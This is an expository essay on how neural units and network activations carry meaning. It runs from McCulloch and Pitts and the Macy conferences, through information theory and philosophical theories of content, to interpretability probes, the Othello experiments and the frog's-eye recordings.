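When pressed at the Hixon Symposium, McCulloch gave a reason that had more to do with method. He took the impulse as his unit because it let him count a system's degrees of freedom, and he could always imitate a continuous effect by adding hypothetical cells to the net, which he said "keeps the theory clean". He had spent years studying how blood supply, acidity and slow voltages alter the thresholds of cells, but for his purposes these effects merely "smear the results", as if an engineer had to keep electronic equipment in tubs of salt water.

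Gerard, summing up the discussion, was "a bit shocked" to hear McCulloch treat everything else as a degradation of a digital mechanism. He noted that McCulloch's own theory of perception relied on the alpha rhythm, a slow electrical wave in the cortex that is not digital. He also doubted that anyone in the room held either extreme view. They disagreed about how much each kind of process matters, and for which kinds of behaviour. McCulloch could reasonably prefer a clean model, but his preference is not evidence about how a brain divides up content.

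### Köhler's fields

Gerard's objection left open the possibility that each cell has its own content, even if that content is graded. The Gestalt psychologists rejected the idea of looking for content in individual cells. They studied perceived forms, such as a square that looks square wherever it falls on the retina, or a chord that remains recognisable in another key although every note has changed. In 1946 the psychologist Heinrich Klüver told the first Macy conference that psychology had no good model of how the brain perceives form. The second conference tried to define "Gestalt" and "field", failed, and decided to wait for Wolfgang Köhler, a founder of the school. He came in October 1947. Pitts and McCulloch attacked his theory as having no basis in evidence, and the American Society for Cybernetics reports that the psychologist Molly Harrower threatened to resign over his reception.

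Köhler set out his case again the following year, in the printed discussion of McCulloch's talk. Nerve impulses carry the outline of an image from the retina to the visual cortex. He suggested that the outline there sets the boundary conditions for a continuous process, such as a pattern of electric currents in the tissue. Each shape would produce its own distribution of current. If the main characteristics of that distribution stay the same when the shape moves or grows, then recognising a square in a new place is no harder to explain than recognising red in a new place. In Köhler's view, McCulloch needed elaborate circuits for this only because he had started by dividing the process into separate impulses.

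Köhler also objected to calling an impulse a proposition. A proposition relates one term to another, as "Paris is in France" relates a city to a country, but a nerve impulse is "a particularly lonely event". Only a neurophysiologist who knows the wiring can infer from an impulse that earlier cells fired, because the impulse "knows nothing of preceding impulses". To Köhler, McCulloch seemed to assume an expert who watches the brain all the time and tells its owner what each impulse means. The 1943 paper has the same gap between the scientist's statement about a cell and the statement that the cell supposedly makes.

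McCulloch's talk had made such an expert more necessary. He now allowed that an impulse could be false if something other than its proper stimulus caused it. For example, pressing on the eyeball makes a person see light where there is none, although it takes many million times more energy than light does. This gives impulses a way to be wrong, which the 1943 account lacked. But McCulloch did not explain who or what determines which cause is the proper one. The biologist Paul Weiss, another speaker in the discussion, would not call the sensation false. He regarded it as a normal product of a visual system that produces light sensations however one excites it. McCulloch's long reply to his critics did not address Köhler's point about propositions.

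Köhler's positive theory is weaker than his criticism. He argued that someone who sees a square can show by their actions that it has four straight sides, parallel in pairs, and equal angles. He concluded that the process in the cortex must have corresponding characteristics, because otherwise the perceived square would guide the actions without the brain's help, which is dualism. But the process only has to determine those properties, not share them. The coordinates (0,0), (0,1), (1,1) and (1,0) determine everything Köhler listed, though the digits themselves don't form a square. If that counts as "corresponding", a pattern of impulses meets his requirement as well as a field does.

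The anatomy of the cortex was also evidence against Köhler's theory. The cortex splits the visual field down the middle and maps the two halves far apart, so when someone looks at the centre of a square, there is no single continuous sheet of tissue over which a field could spread. McCulloch added in 1953 that Köhler's fields conserve current, whereas real cortex has sources and sinks.

### Universals as averages

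McCulloch and Pitts had their own answer to Klüver, which they published in 1947 as "How we know universals". A universal here is what all instances of a kind have in common, such as squareness. McCulloch explained the theory at the Hixon Symposium. To have an idea is to compute something that stays the same while the input goes through a group of transformations. A group is a set of changes, such as shifts to the left and right, in which every change can be undone and any two in succession amount to another change in the set. The recipe is to apply every transformation to the input, give each result a number by some fixed rule, and take the average:

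a(φ) = (1/n) Σ f(Tφ)

Here φ is the input, T stands for each of the n transformations in turn, and f is the rule.

In a ring of six cells, each cell is either active (1) or silent (0). One pattern has two neighbouring active cells, and the other has two active cells with a silent one between them. The rule gives 1 if cells 1 and 2 are both active, and 0 otherwise.

| Shift | Neighbouring pair | Value | Spaced pair | Value |
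|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110000 | 1 | 101000 | 0 |
| 1 | 011000 | 0 | 010100 | 0 |
| 2 | 001100 | 0 | 001010 | 0 |
| 3 | 000110 | 0 | 000101 | 0 |
| 4 | 000011 | 0 | 100010 | 0 |
| 5 | 100001 | 0 | 010001 | 0 |
| Average | | 1/6 | | 0 |

Starting from 000110 instead of 110000 only changes the order of the rows. The average therefore depends on the pattern's shape but not its position, and a neighbouring pair scores 1/6 anywhere on the ring.

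The rule determines how much of the shape the average preserves. If the rule tests only whether cell 1 is active, both patterns score 1/3, because the average depends only on the number of active cells. No rule about a pair of cells can distinguish 110100 from its mirror image, 101100, but a rule that tests whether cells 1, 2 and 4 are all active can. McCulloch said that specifying a figure completely would take as many averages as the original had dimensions, though a few are usually enough. Invariance alone is not enough for an idea, since a circuit that outputs 0 for every input is invariant but recognises nothing.

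McCulloch also proposed circuits that could do this in a brain. The auditory cortex lays out pitch along a line, with octaves at nearly equal distances, so changing a chord's key slides its pattern along the cortex. He imagined sheets of relays stacked above the input. Signals rise through the sheets at a slant, and a relay fires only if a slanting signal meets a pulse sweeping through its sheet. The relay's output drops straight down, landing some distance along from where the signal started, and higher sheets shift it further. A pulse that excites the sheets one after another therefore slides the chord through every position. The output goes to the next area of cortex, where each kind of chord produces the most activity at its own spot, whatever the key. McCulloch read activity at that spot as the proposition that there was some pitch at which this chord sounded, although a kind of chord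 is itself a concept and cannot be true or false.

McCulloch suggested that the alpha rhythm was the sweeping pulse. It runs at about ten cycles a second, roughly the number of chords or shapes a person can tell apart in that time, and fever raises both rates. He admitted that the match might be a coincidence. The psychologist Donald Lindsley objected that a flash of light stops the alpha rhythm, so the sweep seems to vanish just when the eye has something to recognise. McCulloch answered that the detailed activity of working cells probably hides it. Karl Lashley, who studied how brain injuries affect behaviour, had a more damaging result. In monkeys, he had removed the region next to the primary visual cortex, where McCulloch placed the later stage of form recognition, and had found no disturbance of vision.

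McCulloch had said in the talk that his particular circuits were "almost certainly wrong at some point". The American Society for Cybernetics reports that at the last Macy conference, in 1953, he reviewed strong arguments that others had made against them and conceded good-naturedly that the work had at least been open to refutation. He called the general theory "merely glorified tautology". No experiment could count against it, because it is a theorem that such averages are invariant, but for the same reason it is no evidence that brains compute them. Gerard had warned the group in 1950 about relying on mathematical models that nobody could check by observation.

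The theory of universals also weakened the first premise of 1943. A net can turn a pattern spread over many cells into a series of impulses in one cell, and back again. McCulloch concluded that nobody can tell in advance what an idea will look like in a brain. His *How Nervous Structures Have Ideas* makes the same point, adding that some invariant figure of activity must occur whenever the structure has the idea, though it need not be an impulse in a particular cell. At the Hixon Symposium he called the notion of a neuron that serves only to recognize squares a caricature, though he thought it partly true of spots in the secondary visual cortex. He still maintained that the most remote abstractions ultimately reduce to atomic propositions, meaning single impulses.

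### Von Neumann on words and nets

Von Neumann admired the 1943 theorems. In his paraphrase, a finite net can carry out any behaviour that someone can describe completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. He thought this refuted the claim that no mechanism could do what brains do. The theorems left open whether the net would fit inside a skull, and whether people can put everything a brain does into words.

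Von Neumann doubted the second for vision. A rule for recognising triangles with straight sides is easy to state, but people also recognise triangles with curved sides, with gaps in their outlines, or indicated only by shading. As the description covers more cases, it grows longer and its boundaries become vaguer. Recognising triangles is only a tiny part of what he called visual analogy, the general ability to see that one thing looks like another. Nobody knew whether a description of that ability would fill a thousand volumes or a million. He suggested that the simplest description of visual likeness may be the wiring diagram of the visual part of the brain.

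His example also shows a limit of the theory of universals. Shifts and changes of size form well-defined groups, so a circuit can work through them. Replacing an outline with shading is neither a shift nor a change of size, and no one had a list of all the changes that leave a triangle looking like a triangle, so the circuit would have nothing to average over.

Gerard asked whether there was a catch in the words "anything that could be put into verbal form". Von Neumann replied that a description of everything the nervous system outwardly does might take 10 or 20 years to write. One could then use the theorems to draw a net that does everything in the description, but he suspected that the net would be much larger than a brain, and possibly too large for the physical universe. He thought the problem worth solving was how an object the size of a brain can do the same things.

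If von Neumann was right, the 1943 programme of reading a net as a set of statements would fail in practice for the most interesting cases, even though the theorems are correct. The statements would exist, but they would be longer and harder to follow than the net. He suggested this only as a possibility. It also doesn't show that the parts of the visual brain have no content, since each cell's content could be easy to state even if the whole can't be summarised.

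### Too few neurons

Von Neumann also remarked, at the Hixon Symposium, that a memory made of impulses circulating in loops would probably need more neurons than the brain has. In March 1949 he sent the sixth Macy conference a message on the subject, which the participants discussed in his absence. He had calculated that the brain's neurons and the connections between them were too few to account for what people can do, and inferred that something else must contribute, such as the biochemical structure inside each neuron. The physiologists were pleased, and McCulloch defended the model. Pitts then showed that the calculation was invalid, though the American Society for Cybernetics, which recounts the episode, does not say where the error lay. Pitts's correction removed an argument for a shortage of neurons but did not show that there are enough.

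How many neurons a brain needs depends on how it uses them. Lashley had suggested in 1948 that the same cells take part, in different combinations, in thousands of memories. Ten cells can represent only ten things if each thing has its own cell, but they can represent 252 if each thing has its own combination of five cells. By 1953 McCulloch was reporting estimates that long-term memory holds between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ yes-or-no items. With the ten billion neurons that he and von Neumann assumed, that comes to at least a thousand items per neuron. He wrote that each item was a change in synapses somewhere in a net, not confined to any one junction.

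### McCulloch's list of agreements

Read alone, McCulloch's 1953 summary suggests that the group had settled most of this in his favour. According to the summary, having ideas requires circuits that compute invariants, nervous components can handle their load of information only through discrete action, and Gestalt notions had led nowhere. McCulloch introduced these points with phrases such as "it became clear" and "was considered", without saying who had found them clear. He claimed only to believe that a majority had accepted the points on his list, and admitted that the group had never agreed unanimously except on pure theory and on facts that only one member had observed.

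Other records support part of the list. Nobody at the Hixon Symposium disputed the theorems about what idealised nets can compute, and von Neumann called them probably the most significant result of their kind up to then. McCulloch, Gerard and von Neumann all accepted that the body uses both digital and analogue processes.

There is no sign of similar agreement that discrete signals carry out all the brain's important functions. Gerard denied this claim in 1946 and again in 1950. Von Neumann, whom historians usually place on the digital side, told Lashley in 1948 that the digital method of computers "may be entirely alien to the nervous system". Klüver, who had no stake in Köhler's theory, criticised both Köhler's fields and McCulloch's digital models in 1950 as too abstract to help explain how anyone sees.

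Some of the people most likely to object were also absent by 1953. Köhler had attended one conference as a guest. Harrower, whom the others had persuaded to stay in 1947, had resigned by the 1949 meeting, and von Neumann had stopped coming.

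## Carrying information and having meaning

McCulloch got his figure of 99 per cent, for the information lost between a nerve and its muscle, by counting the states each can be in. The figure would have been the same if the impulses had meant something else, or nothing. Communication engineers deliberately counted without regard to meaning. By the end of the Macy conferences, the group had also heard two attempts to bring meaning back in. Claude Shannon and the British physicist Donald MacKay spoke at the eighth conference, in 1951. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel spoke at the tenth, in 1953, about a theory he had developed with Carnap, who had taught Pitts.

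### How improbable a signal is

Shannon published his theory in 1948, while he was at Bell Telephone Laboratories. The designer of a telephone line cannot know what callers will say, so the line has to cope with any message they might choose. What matters to the designer is the range of possible messages and the probability of each. In Shannon's theory a signal with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a rare signal carries more than a common one. The average for a source is its entropy:

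H = Σ p log₂(1/p)

Suppose a harbour office shows a green lamp at night if all the boats are in and a red lamp if one is missing, and all the boats are in on seven nights out of eight. Green carries 0.19 bits and red carries 3 bits, so the average, which is Shannon's measure of information, is 0.54 bits a night. If the office swaps the two colours, red carries 0.19 bits and green carries 3, and the average is still 0.54. But a watcher who hasn't heard about the swap will believe the opposite of the truth every night.

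In his introduction to Shannon's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Warren Weaver warned that two messages can be equal in information although one is full of meaning and the other is nonsense. He added that the engineering might still matter to the study of meaning, even if engineers could ignore what messages meant.

It does matter, because Shannon's theory also measures how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This is mutual information:

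I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. The lamp's colour leaves no doubt about the boats for anyone who knows the code, so the mutual information between colour and boats is the full 0.54 bits, both before and after the swap. But mutual information is symmetric, as Yetman (2025) notes in *Representation in large language models*. Smoke carries as much information about fire as fire does about smoke. Meaning is not symmetric in this way, since nobody would say that a fire means smoke.

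### What a message makes its receiver ready to do

MacKay started from the receiver of a message, who at any moment is ready to do certain things if certain circumstances arise. If a neighbour mentions that the gate is open, a dog's owner may carry on reading, but she will now call the dog back if it goes outside. In the papers collected as *Information, Mechanism and Meaning* (MacKay, 1969), he identified the meaning of a message with the way it selects one state of readiness from all those the receiver could be in. If the neighbour repeats the remark, it changes nothing, but it has the same meaning because it selects the same state. MacKay also distinguished the state a speaker intends to produce from the state the listener ends up in.

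His account reflects the harbour office's swap. Once the watcher has learned the new code, green makes him ready to launch the lifeboat instead of going to bed, as before.

MacKay kept Shannon's measure under the name "selective information" and added "structural information", which concerns how the receiver is to interpret a message. According to Kirk Steen's outline of Hayles's chapter on the conferences, Shannon and Wiener's definition became the usual one in the United States and MacKay's in Britain. Engineers could not yet quantify MacKay's model because they would have needed to know the receiver's states of readiness. Only another observer could determine those, and that observer would have states of readiness too.

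MacKay's definition also leaves out truth. A red signal that makes the watcher ready to launch the lifeboat does so whether or not a boat is missing. We can say that he launched it unnecessarily only by checking the signal against the boats in the harbour.

### What a statement rules out

Bar-Hillel and Carnap based their account on truth, without reference to a receiver. They defined a statement's content as the set of possible states of the world it rules out. Their example was a world with three people, a, b and c, and two properties, being male and being young. Each person can have both properties, either one or neither, which makes four possibilities per person and 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible states.

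"a is male" rules out the 32 states in which a is not male. "a is male or b is young" rules out only the 16 in which a is not male and b is not young. If all 64 states are equally likely, the share that a statement rules out gives one measure of how much it says, which Bar-Hillel and Carnap called cont. Their second measure, inf, is in bits:

inf = log₂(1/(1 − cont))

| Statement | States ruled out | cont | inf (bits) |
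|---|---|---|---|
| a is male or a is not male | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a is male or b is young | 16 | 1/4 | 0.42 |
| a is male | 32 | 1/2 | 1 |
| a is male and b is young | 48 | 3/4 | 2 |
| a is male and a is not male | 64 | 1 | infinite |

The two measures add up differently. "a is male" and "b is young" have 1 bit each, and their conjunction has 2. Each statement has a cont value of 1/2, but the conjunction's cont value is only 3/4, because the statements rule out 16 states in common, which addition would count twice.

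The last row looks odd because a contradiction is rated the most informative statement of all. Bar-Hillel and Carnap accepted this. A contradiction rules out every possibility, including the actual one, so it is too informative to be true. Their measures depend on how much a statement rules out, so even a false statement can be highly informative.

The formula for inf has the same form as Shannon's, but it uses the probabilities of states of the world, whereas his uses the probabilities of signals. If a parrot says "a is male" every minute, each utterance carries no information in Shannon's sense because it is fully expected, but the statement still rules out 32 states. If speakers swap the meanings of "male" and "young", "a is male" rules out a different set of 32 states. The amount of information stays the same, as Shannon's did after the swap of colours, but the content changes because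 Bar-Hillel and Carnap identify content with the set of states ruled out, not with the size of that set.

They could do this because they had stipulated what the words of their language mean. Nobody has stipulated what a nerve cell's firing means. The heat cell in the 1943 net, for example, fires if the heat receptor has just fired or if a cold touch has just ended. Its firing depends on whether the heat receptor fired one step earlier and whether the cold receptor fired two and three steps earlier. These three yes-or-no conditions give eight possible states. If firing means "heat", it rules out four of them and conveys 1 bit. If it means "heat or brief cold", it rules out three and conveys 0.68 bits. Bar-Hillel and Carnap's theory assigns an amount of information to each reading but gives no reason to prefer either.

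### The disjunction problem

Philosophers later tried to derive content from correlation, and Shannon's influence on them is documented. Adams's *The Informational Turn in Philosophy* describes how they used information theory to explain perception, cognition and action, and to show that mental states get their content from their informational origins. Fred Dretske did the most to develop the idea, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). On his definition, a signal carries the information that something is so only if the probability that it is so is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, and less than 1 given that knowledge alone.

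It follows that nothing can carry false information. If a state's content were just the information it carries, no state could misrepresent anything, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out. But people sometimes mistake horses for cows on dark nights, and a theory of belief has to allow for such mistakes.

The heat illusion shows how the trouble arises. Suppose the eight states are equally likely. The cell fires in five of them, and the heat receptor has fired in four of those five, so the probability of heat given firing is 4/5. On Dretske's definition, the cell's firing therefore never carries the information that there was heat, even when there was. It carries the information that there was heat or brief cold, since one or the other always precedes it. Relaxing the definition does not help. The mutual information between the cell and heat is 0.55 bits, while between the cell and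 "heat or brief cold" it is 0.95 bits, the maximum for a cell that fires this often, so a theorist who looks for the strongest correlation will choose the disjunction.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Anything that triggers a state by mistake can be counted as part of what the state means, so the triggering is no longer a mistake. The second premise of the 1943 paper creates this problem for the heat illusion, because it makes the cell's firing a correct signal of "heat or brief cold."

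Dretske proposed in 1981 that content gets fixed while a person learns a concept. If a child learns the concept "cow" from good examples, her inner state carries the information that there is a cow, and it keeps that content when a horse later triggers it. Fodor replied that a horse on a dark night would have triggered the state during the learning period too, had one been there. The state therefore carried the information "cow or horse on a dark night" all along, and the teacher's choice of examples only hid this.

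### What a state is for

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske turned to what a state does. Many states inside an animal correlate with something outside it, and learning sometimes connects such a state to a movement because of that correlation. For example, an animal can learn to avoid a kind of caterpillar that tastes foul. The state then has the function of indicating caterpillars of that kind, and it can be wrong because it can fail to perform that function.

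In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Ruth Millikan placed even more weight on how a signal is used. She held that a signal means whatever has to be true for the mechanisms that use it to do what selection preserved them for doing. Beavers slap the water with their tails when they sense danger, and other beavers dive. Diving helps them only if there is danger, so the slap means danger. It would still mean danger even if most slaps were false alarms, because missing one real predator is worse for beavers than many needless dives. On her account, a signal can therefore correlate only weakly with what it means.

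This explains which stimulus is the proper one for an impulse, an explanation McCulloch lacked in 1948. It also shows a gap in the 1943 example, where the net ends with the heat cell and nothing uses that cell's output.

Suppose the cell's firing makes an animal pull back its paw, and that this reflex spread because it saved the animal's ancestors from burns. The firing then means heat, and it is false when a brief touch of cold causes it. Suppose that in another species the same firing makes the animal look at whatever touched it, and that this reflex spread because it revealed insects, warm or cold. If a beetle causes the firing with a brief touch of cold, the firing is true. The two animals have identical nets, and their cells fire under identical conditions. If Millikan is right, the 1943 paper's second premise is false, because what makes a unit fire does not determine its content.

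Fodor thought that selection could not settle the matter either. A frog snaps at flies, but also at small black pellets. Where frogs evolved, nearly every small dark moving thing was a fly, so selection would have favoured the same frogs whether their inner signal meant "fly" or "small dark moving thing". Millikan's answer is that the frog's stomach needs food, and the fly's being dark does the frog no good. But by that reasoning the paw reflex might concern burns rather than heat, and then the firing would also be false when a warm but harmless stone triggered it. Her approach rules out some readings of a signal but does not always leave just one.

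Her account also makes content depend on history. If lightning happened to assemble a perfect copy of an animal, the copy would behave like the original, but its states would mean nothing, because selection had not shaped them. Many philosophers find this conclusion hard to accept.

Fodor's own solution made no use of history. He argued that a horse can set off the "cow" state only because cows do, whereas cows would set it off even if horses did not. This one-way dependence marks the horse as the error. The 1943 net fails this test because its heat and cold receptors reach the heat cell by separate connections, and cutting either one leaves the other working. Fodor's rule therefore gives the disjunction again.

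### What a probe shows

An interpretability researcher can record and change any activation in a network, which no physiologist at the Macy conferences could do with a brain. Yet the most common tool, the probe, still measures correlation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, links probes to Shannon's theory. A probe assigns a probability to each possible value of a property, and its average loss, in bits, measures how far those probabilities are from the truth. That loss cannot be lower than the uncertainty about the property that remains once the activations are known. If half the sentences in a test have singular subjects and half have plural subjects, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. A probe with a loss of 0.2 bits then shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about grammatical number.

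Failure shows less. The information might be missing, or it might be there in a form that this probe cannot read.

A probe's success is also easy to overrate. Harding notes that activations preserve most of what was in the input text, so a powerful enough probe can compute a property itself. Similarly, a calculator with a camera could get 391 from a photograph of 17 × 23, but all the arithmetic would happen in the calculator. Yonatan Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) lists several things that researchers have inferred from a good score, including that the representation is of high quality and that the information is easy to extract. The same score can support one of these claims without supporting the other.

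John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect probes that learn a task themselves rather than reading the answer from the network. The researcher gives each word a fixed random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Since the labels follow no rule, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. Suppose two probes identify nouns and verbs with 97 per cent accuracy. If one scores 60 per cent on the random labels and the other 94, their selectivities are 37 and 3 points, and the second probe's success is weak evidence about the network.

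A control task tests only the probe, so finding out whether the network uses the information still takes an intervention. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give the example of a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusal from a layer's activations, then refusal is decodable there. But the layer may not represent or compute refusal, because an earlier layer might encode another concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer does influence refusal under the conditions tested, though it may not be the only mechanism, and the result may not hold for new ways of tricking the model. It takes still stronger evidence to show that the model would have refused in a particular conversation if some activation had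 been different. Joshi and colleagues also mention cases in which a probe was highly accurate, but pushing activations along the direction it found did not reliably change the model's behaviour.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding turns the conditions that philosophers added to correlation into tests. She proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. She calls these criteria building blocks for a theory of representation, not a definition. She draws them from philosophers of cognitive science such as Nicholas Shea and intends them to suit the successors of both Dretske and Millikan. She uses Shannon's measure of information under its own name and for its original purpose, so this part of the method meets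 the standard for inheritance, whereas her use criterion merely resembles MacKay's readiness.

Harding points out that a single activation has no mutual information with anything. Information is a relation between things that vary, and one fixed list of numbers does not vary. The activation's content depends on the whole range of activations the network produces for different inputs, and on a way of decoding them. The same is true of a single nerve impulse, so a psychon by itself does not meet even the information criterion.

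To test whether a system uses information about a property, a researcher makes the property harder to read from the activations and checks whether the system's performance gets worse. Harding's example is "The man with the children [blank] at us", where a language model should give "waves" a higher probability than "wave". If it stops doing so after the researcher removes the information about singular and plural, it seems to have been using that information. But the same change might have disrupted the model's analysis of which noun goes with which verb. Harding therefore requires that probes for other properties give about the same results before and after the intervention. No one can check every property, so she recommends checking all those that appear in a plausible explanation of the behaviour.

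Some popular methods fail this requirement. In one, researchers train a linear probe for a property, delete everything in the activations that the probe can read, and repeat this on what is left until no linear probe works. Harding objects that this can also delete information about other properties, and that non-linear probes can still recover the targeted one. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, cite this as a case where a philosophical account of content led to practical advice.

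Her test for misrepresentation instead corrects a suspected error. Suppose a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. The researcher changes the activations so that probes read "waltzes" as a noun, while changing as little else as possible. If the model then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the suspicion was right. If it does not, the explanation fails, at least for that part of the network.

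Applying Harding's test to the heat cell would mean silencing the cell after a brief touch of cold. The animal that pulls back its paw would do better, because it would no longer drop a harmless cold object, so the firing was an error. The animal that looks for insects would do worse, because it would miss the beetle, so in its case the firing was correct. The test agrees with Millikan's theory in both cases by relying on a measure of how well the system performs its task. For a trained network, the obvious measure is how well it does what its designers trained it to do. But as Harding says, a language model goes through several rounds of training with different objectives, and users then give it tasks that nobody trained it for. An internal state could be in error by one of these standards and correct by another.

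### Whether a representation has to be able to be wrong

Two later accounts drop the third criterion, misrepresentation. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein accept criteria similar to Harding's for information and use, but consider misrepresentation redundant for their purposes. They focus on belief and add further conditions for it.

Yetman rejects the criterion on principle. He gives four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in producing that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in circumstances do not disrupt it.

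He has two complaints about Harding's version. One is that it ties a representation to a single task. Someone with a map of Toronto can use it to get from any point in the city to any other, and it would be strange to say they have a different representation for each trip. This seems right, and it matters for safety because a developer who finds a representation in one test wants to know whether it will affect behaviour elsewhere.

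The other complaint is that accuracy does not explain success. A driver who holds an accurate map upside down will get lost, while a driver who stays on the highways will do well with a map that is right only about the highways. Yetman concludes that success and failure depend on both a representation's accuracy and how a system uses it, so the possibility of error need not be among the criteria.

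The examples do show that, but the second works only because the map has a content that most of the streets fail to match, so it assumes the possibility that Harding wanted to test for. Without such a test, Yetman's conditions don't settle which of several rival contents a state has. The heat cell carries information about heat and about "heat or brief cold". The animal uses both, and the cell plays the same causal role in withdrawing the paw under either description, so by his conditions it represents both. That may be acceptable for his purpose, which is to show that language models have representations of some kind and do not just look answers up in a table. But an inspector who needs to know whether a model has made a mistake has to know which content the state has.

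### Structure, and a game of Othello

Williams and colleagues point to a family of theories that explain meaning by structure instead of correlation. A map represents a city because the distances on the paper match the distances between the streets, and a network's internal states might match the world in a similar way.

Yetman describes an experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) gave a language model sixty examples pairing the numerical codes of colours with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The correct name was among the model's three likeliest answers 34 per cent of the time. They then rotated the whole arrangement, so that every code had a new name but the distances between colours stayed the same. The model scored 36 per cent on this version, whose pairs it could hardly have memorised, and 13 per cent when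 names were assigned at random. It had apparently learned how colours relate to one another. But since it did about as well after the rotation, the sixty examples, rather than those relations, must have determined which position counted as orange and which as blue. Structure narrows down the possible contents, but something outside the structure still has to connect it to the world.

The evidence for the network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on Othello is stronger than for most. It was trained only on lists of moves, without a board or the rules, yet at its best 99.99 per cent of its moves were legal. To test whether it had memorised games, the researchers retrained it without a quarter of the possible lines of play. It still made legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time on games from the full set, which is strong evidence that it did not rely on a table of stored answers.

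The probe result alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because the list of moves determines the position of every piece, so any network that kept the list intact would carry full information about the board. The intervention that turned a black piece white matters more, because it is evidence that the network uses this information. Harding's test for error would start from one of the rare illegal moves. If the probes showed a wrong piece at that point, and correcting it led to a legal move, the network had misrepresented the board.

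Even a positive result could be read in two ways. The state might stand for a black piece on e4, or for which moves tend to follow lists like this one in transcripts. The network has only ever processed transcripts, and an intervention that changes the piece on e4 also changes which moves should follow. Harding allows that when no intervention can change one property without changing the other, it may be indeterminate which of them a network represents. Yetman leaves open whether language models represent the wider world or only features of text.

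## One cell or many: where a representation is located

The 1943 net had a dedicated cell for heat, whereas the Othello probes had to combine the activations of many units to find the black piece on e4. In a local representation, each thing has its own unit, which stands for nothing else. In a distributed representation, many units represent each thing, and each unit helps represent many things. An observer can therefore read a local representation one unit at a time, but has to read many units together in a distributed one, because a single active unit gives little information by itself.

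### The frog's eye

Sixteen years after their paper on logic, McCulloch and Pitts took part in a study of real nerve fibres with Lettvin and Maturana. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959) describes how they recorded from single fibres of a frog's optic nerve and looked for the kind of object that made each one fire most. Earlier physiologists had used small spots of light, which would be suitable if the eye sent the brain a point-by-point copy of the image. Lettvin and colleagues suspected that the eye had already sorted the image into patterns. They compared the eye to a man who watches the clouds and reports to a weather station in code. If his code has words only for kinds of cloud, it can't be worked out by flashing lights at him and seeing what he reports.

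The frog lay on a cork platform, facing the inside of a grey aluminium bowl 14 inches across. Magnets held small objects to the inner surface, and the experimenters moved the objects with a larger magnet outside. Apart from a few that measured overall darkness, the fibres fell into four classes. A fibre's receptive field is the patch of the visual world where objects affect it. Its width is measured in degrees, and the full moon is about half a degree wide.

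| Class | What makes the fibre fire | Width of receptive field |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | a sharp edge, moving or at rest | about 2° |
| Convexity | a small dark object that moves against its background | 7° in one example |
| Moving edge | any visible edge, but only while it moves | about 12° |
| Dimming | a sudden drop in light | about 15° |

The convexity fibres impressed the experimenters most. Such a fibre responded to a dark object up to 3° wide but ignored a long straight edge. If the object stopped inside the field, the fibre kept firing, but a tenth of a second of darkness ended the response permanently. In one test they waved a large colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's point of view, and the fibre did not respond. When they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, it responded strongly. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both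 together, the response disappeared.

Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". They are better known as "bug detectors". According to Gross's *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (2002), the British physiologist Horace Barlow had already used that term in 1953 for cells in the frog's retina.

But the photograph test used a bug-sized object rather than a real bug. The recordings support a longer description: something small, dark and sharply outlined that moves independently of its background. "Bug" can replace this description only because most things that fit it near a pond are insects, and frogs eat insects. Frogs also snap at pellets, as in Fodor's example, and will starve when surrounded by food that doesn't move. The frog on the cork platform did not try to move, so the recordings cover only the path from the object to the fibre. As with the two paw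 reflexes, if the same recordings came from an animal that fled from wasps, the fibre would need a different name.

A convexity fibre's response depended on an object's size, its curvature and how jerkily it moved, so a middling response could have several causes. This is a further difficulty for Lettvin and colleagues' view that a fibre measures how much a stimulus has of the quality that excites the fibre most. Some fibres were also intermediate between the contrast and convexity classes.

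The arrangement of the fibres in the brain suggests how a frog might resolve such ambiguity. The four classes of fibre end in four separate layers, each of which forms a map of the retina. The maps line up, so a brain cell with a branch running through all four layers receives four measurements of the same place. Lettvin and colleagues suggested that a region with one combination of measurements, surrounded by a different combination, probably shows a single object. They therefore proposed, in the same study that made the bug detector famous, that later cells respond to combinations. They found no deeper cells that responded like any of the fibres.

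### Pandemonium and Barlow's five dogmas

Lettvin and colleagues thanked Oliver Selfridge, whose experiments with pattern-recognising machines had helped drive them to their work. Selfridge had studied mathematics under Wiener. He presented his best-known system, Pandemonium, at a conference in Teddington, England, in 1958. He told Husbands in *An Interview with Oliver Selfridge* that he took the name from Milton.

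Pandemonium (Selfridge, 1959) consists of small programs called demons. Each lower-level demon measures one feature of the input. Each demon above them stands for one possible answer, such as a letter, and adds up the measurements, giving some more weight than others. A final demon picks the answer with the highest total. The system can still recognize a badly drawn A with no crossbar if the slanting strokes give A a higher total than any other letter, whereas a strict test requiring both strokes and crossbar would reject it. The system learns by changing the weights and by replacing feature demons that contribute little to the answers. Selfridge argued that such nearly independent modules are easier to modify than a machine whose parts all interact.

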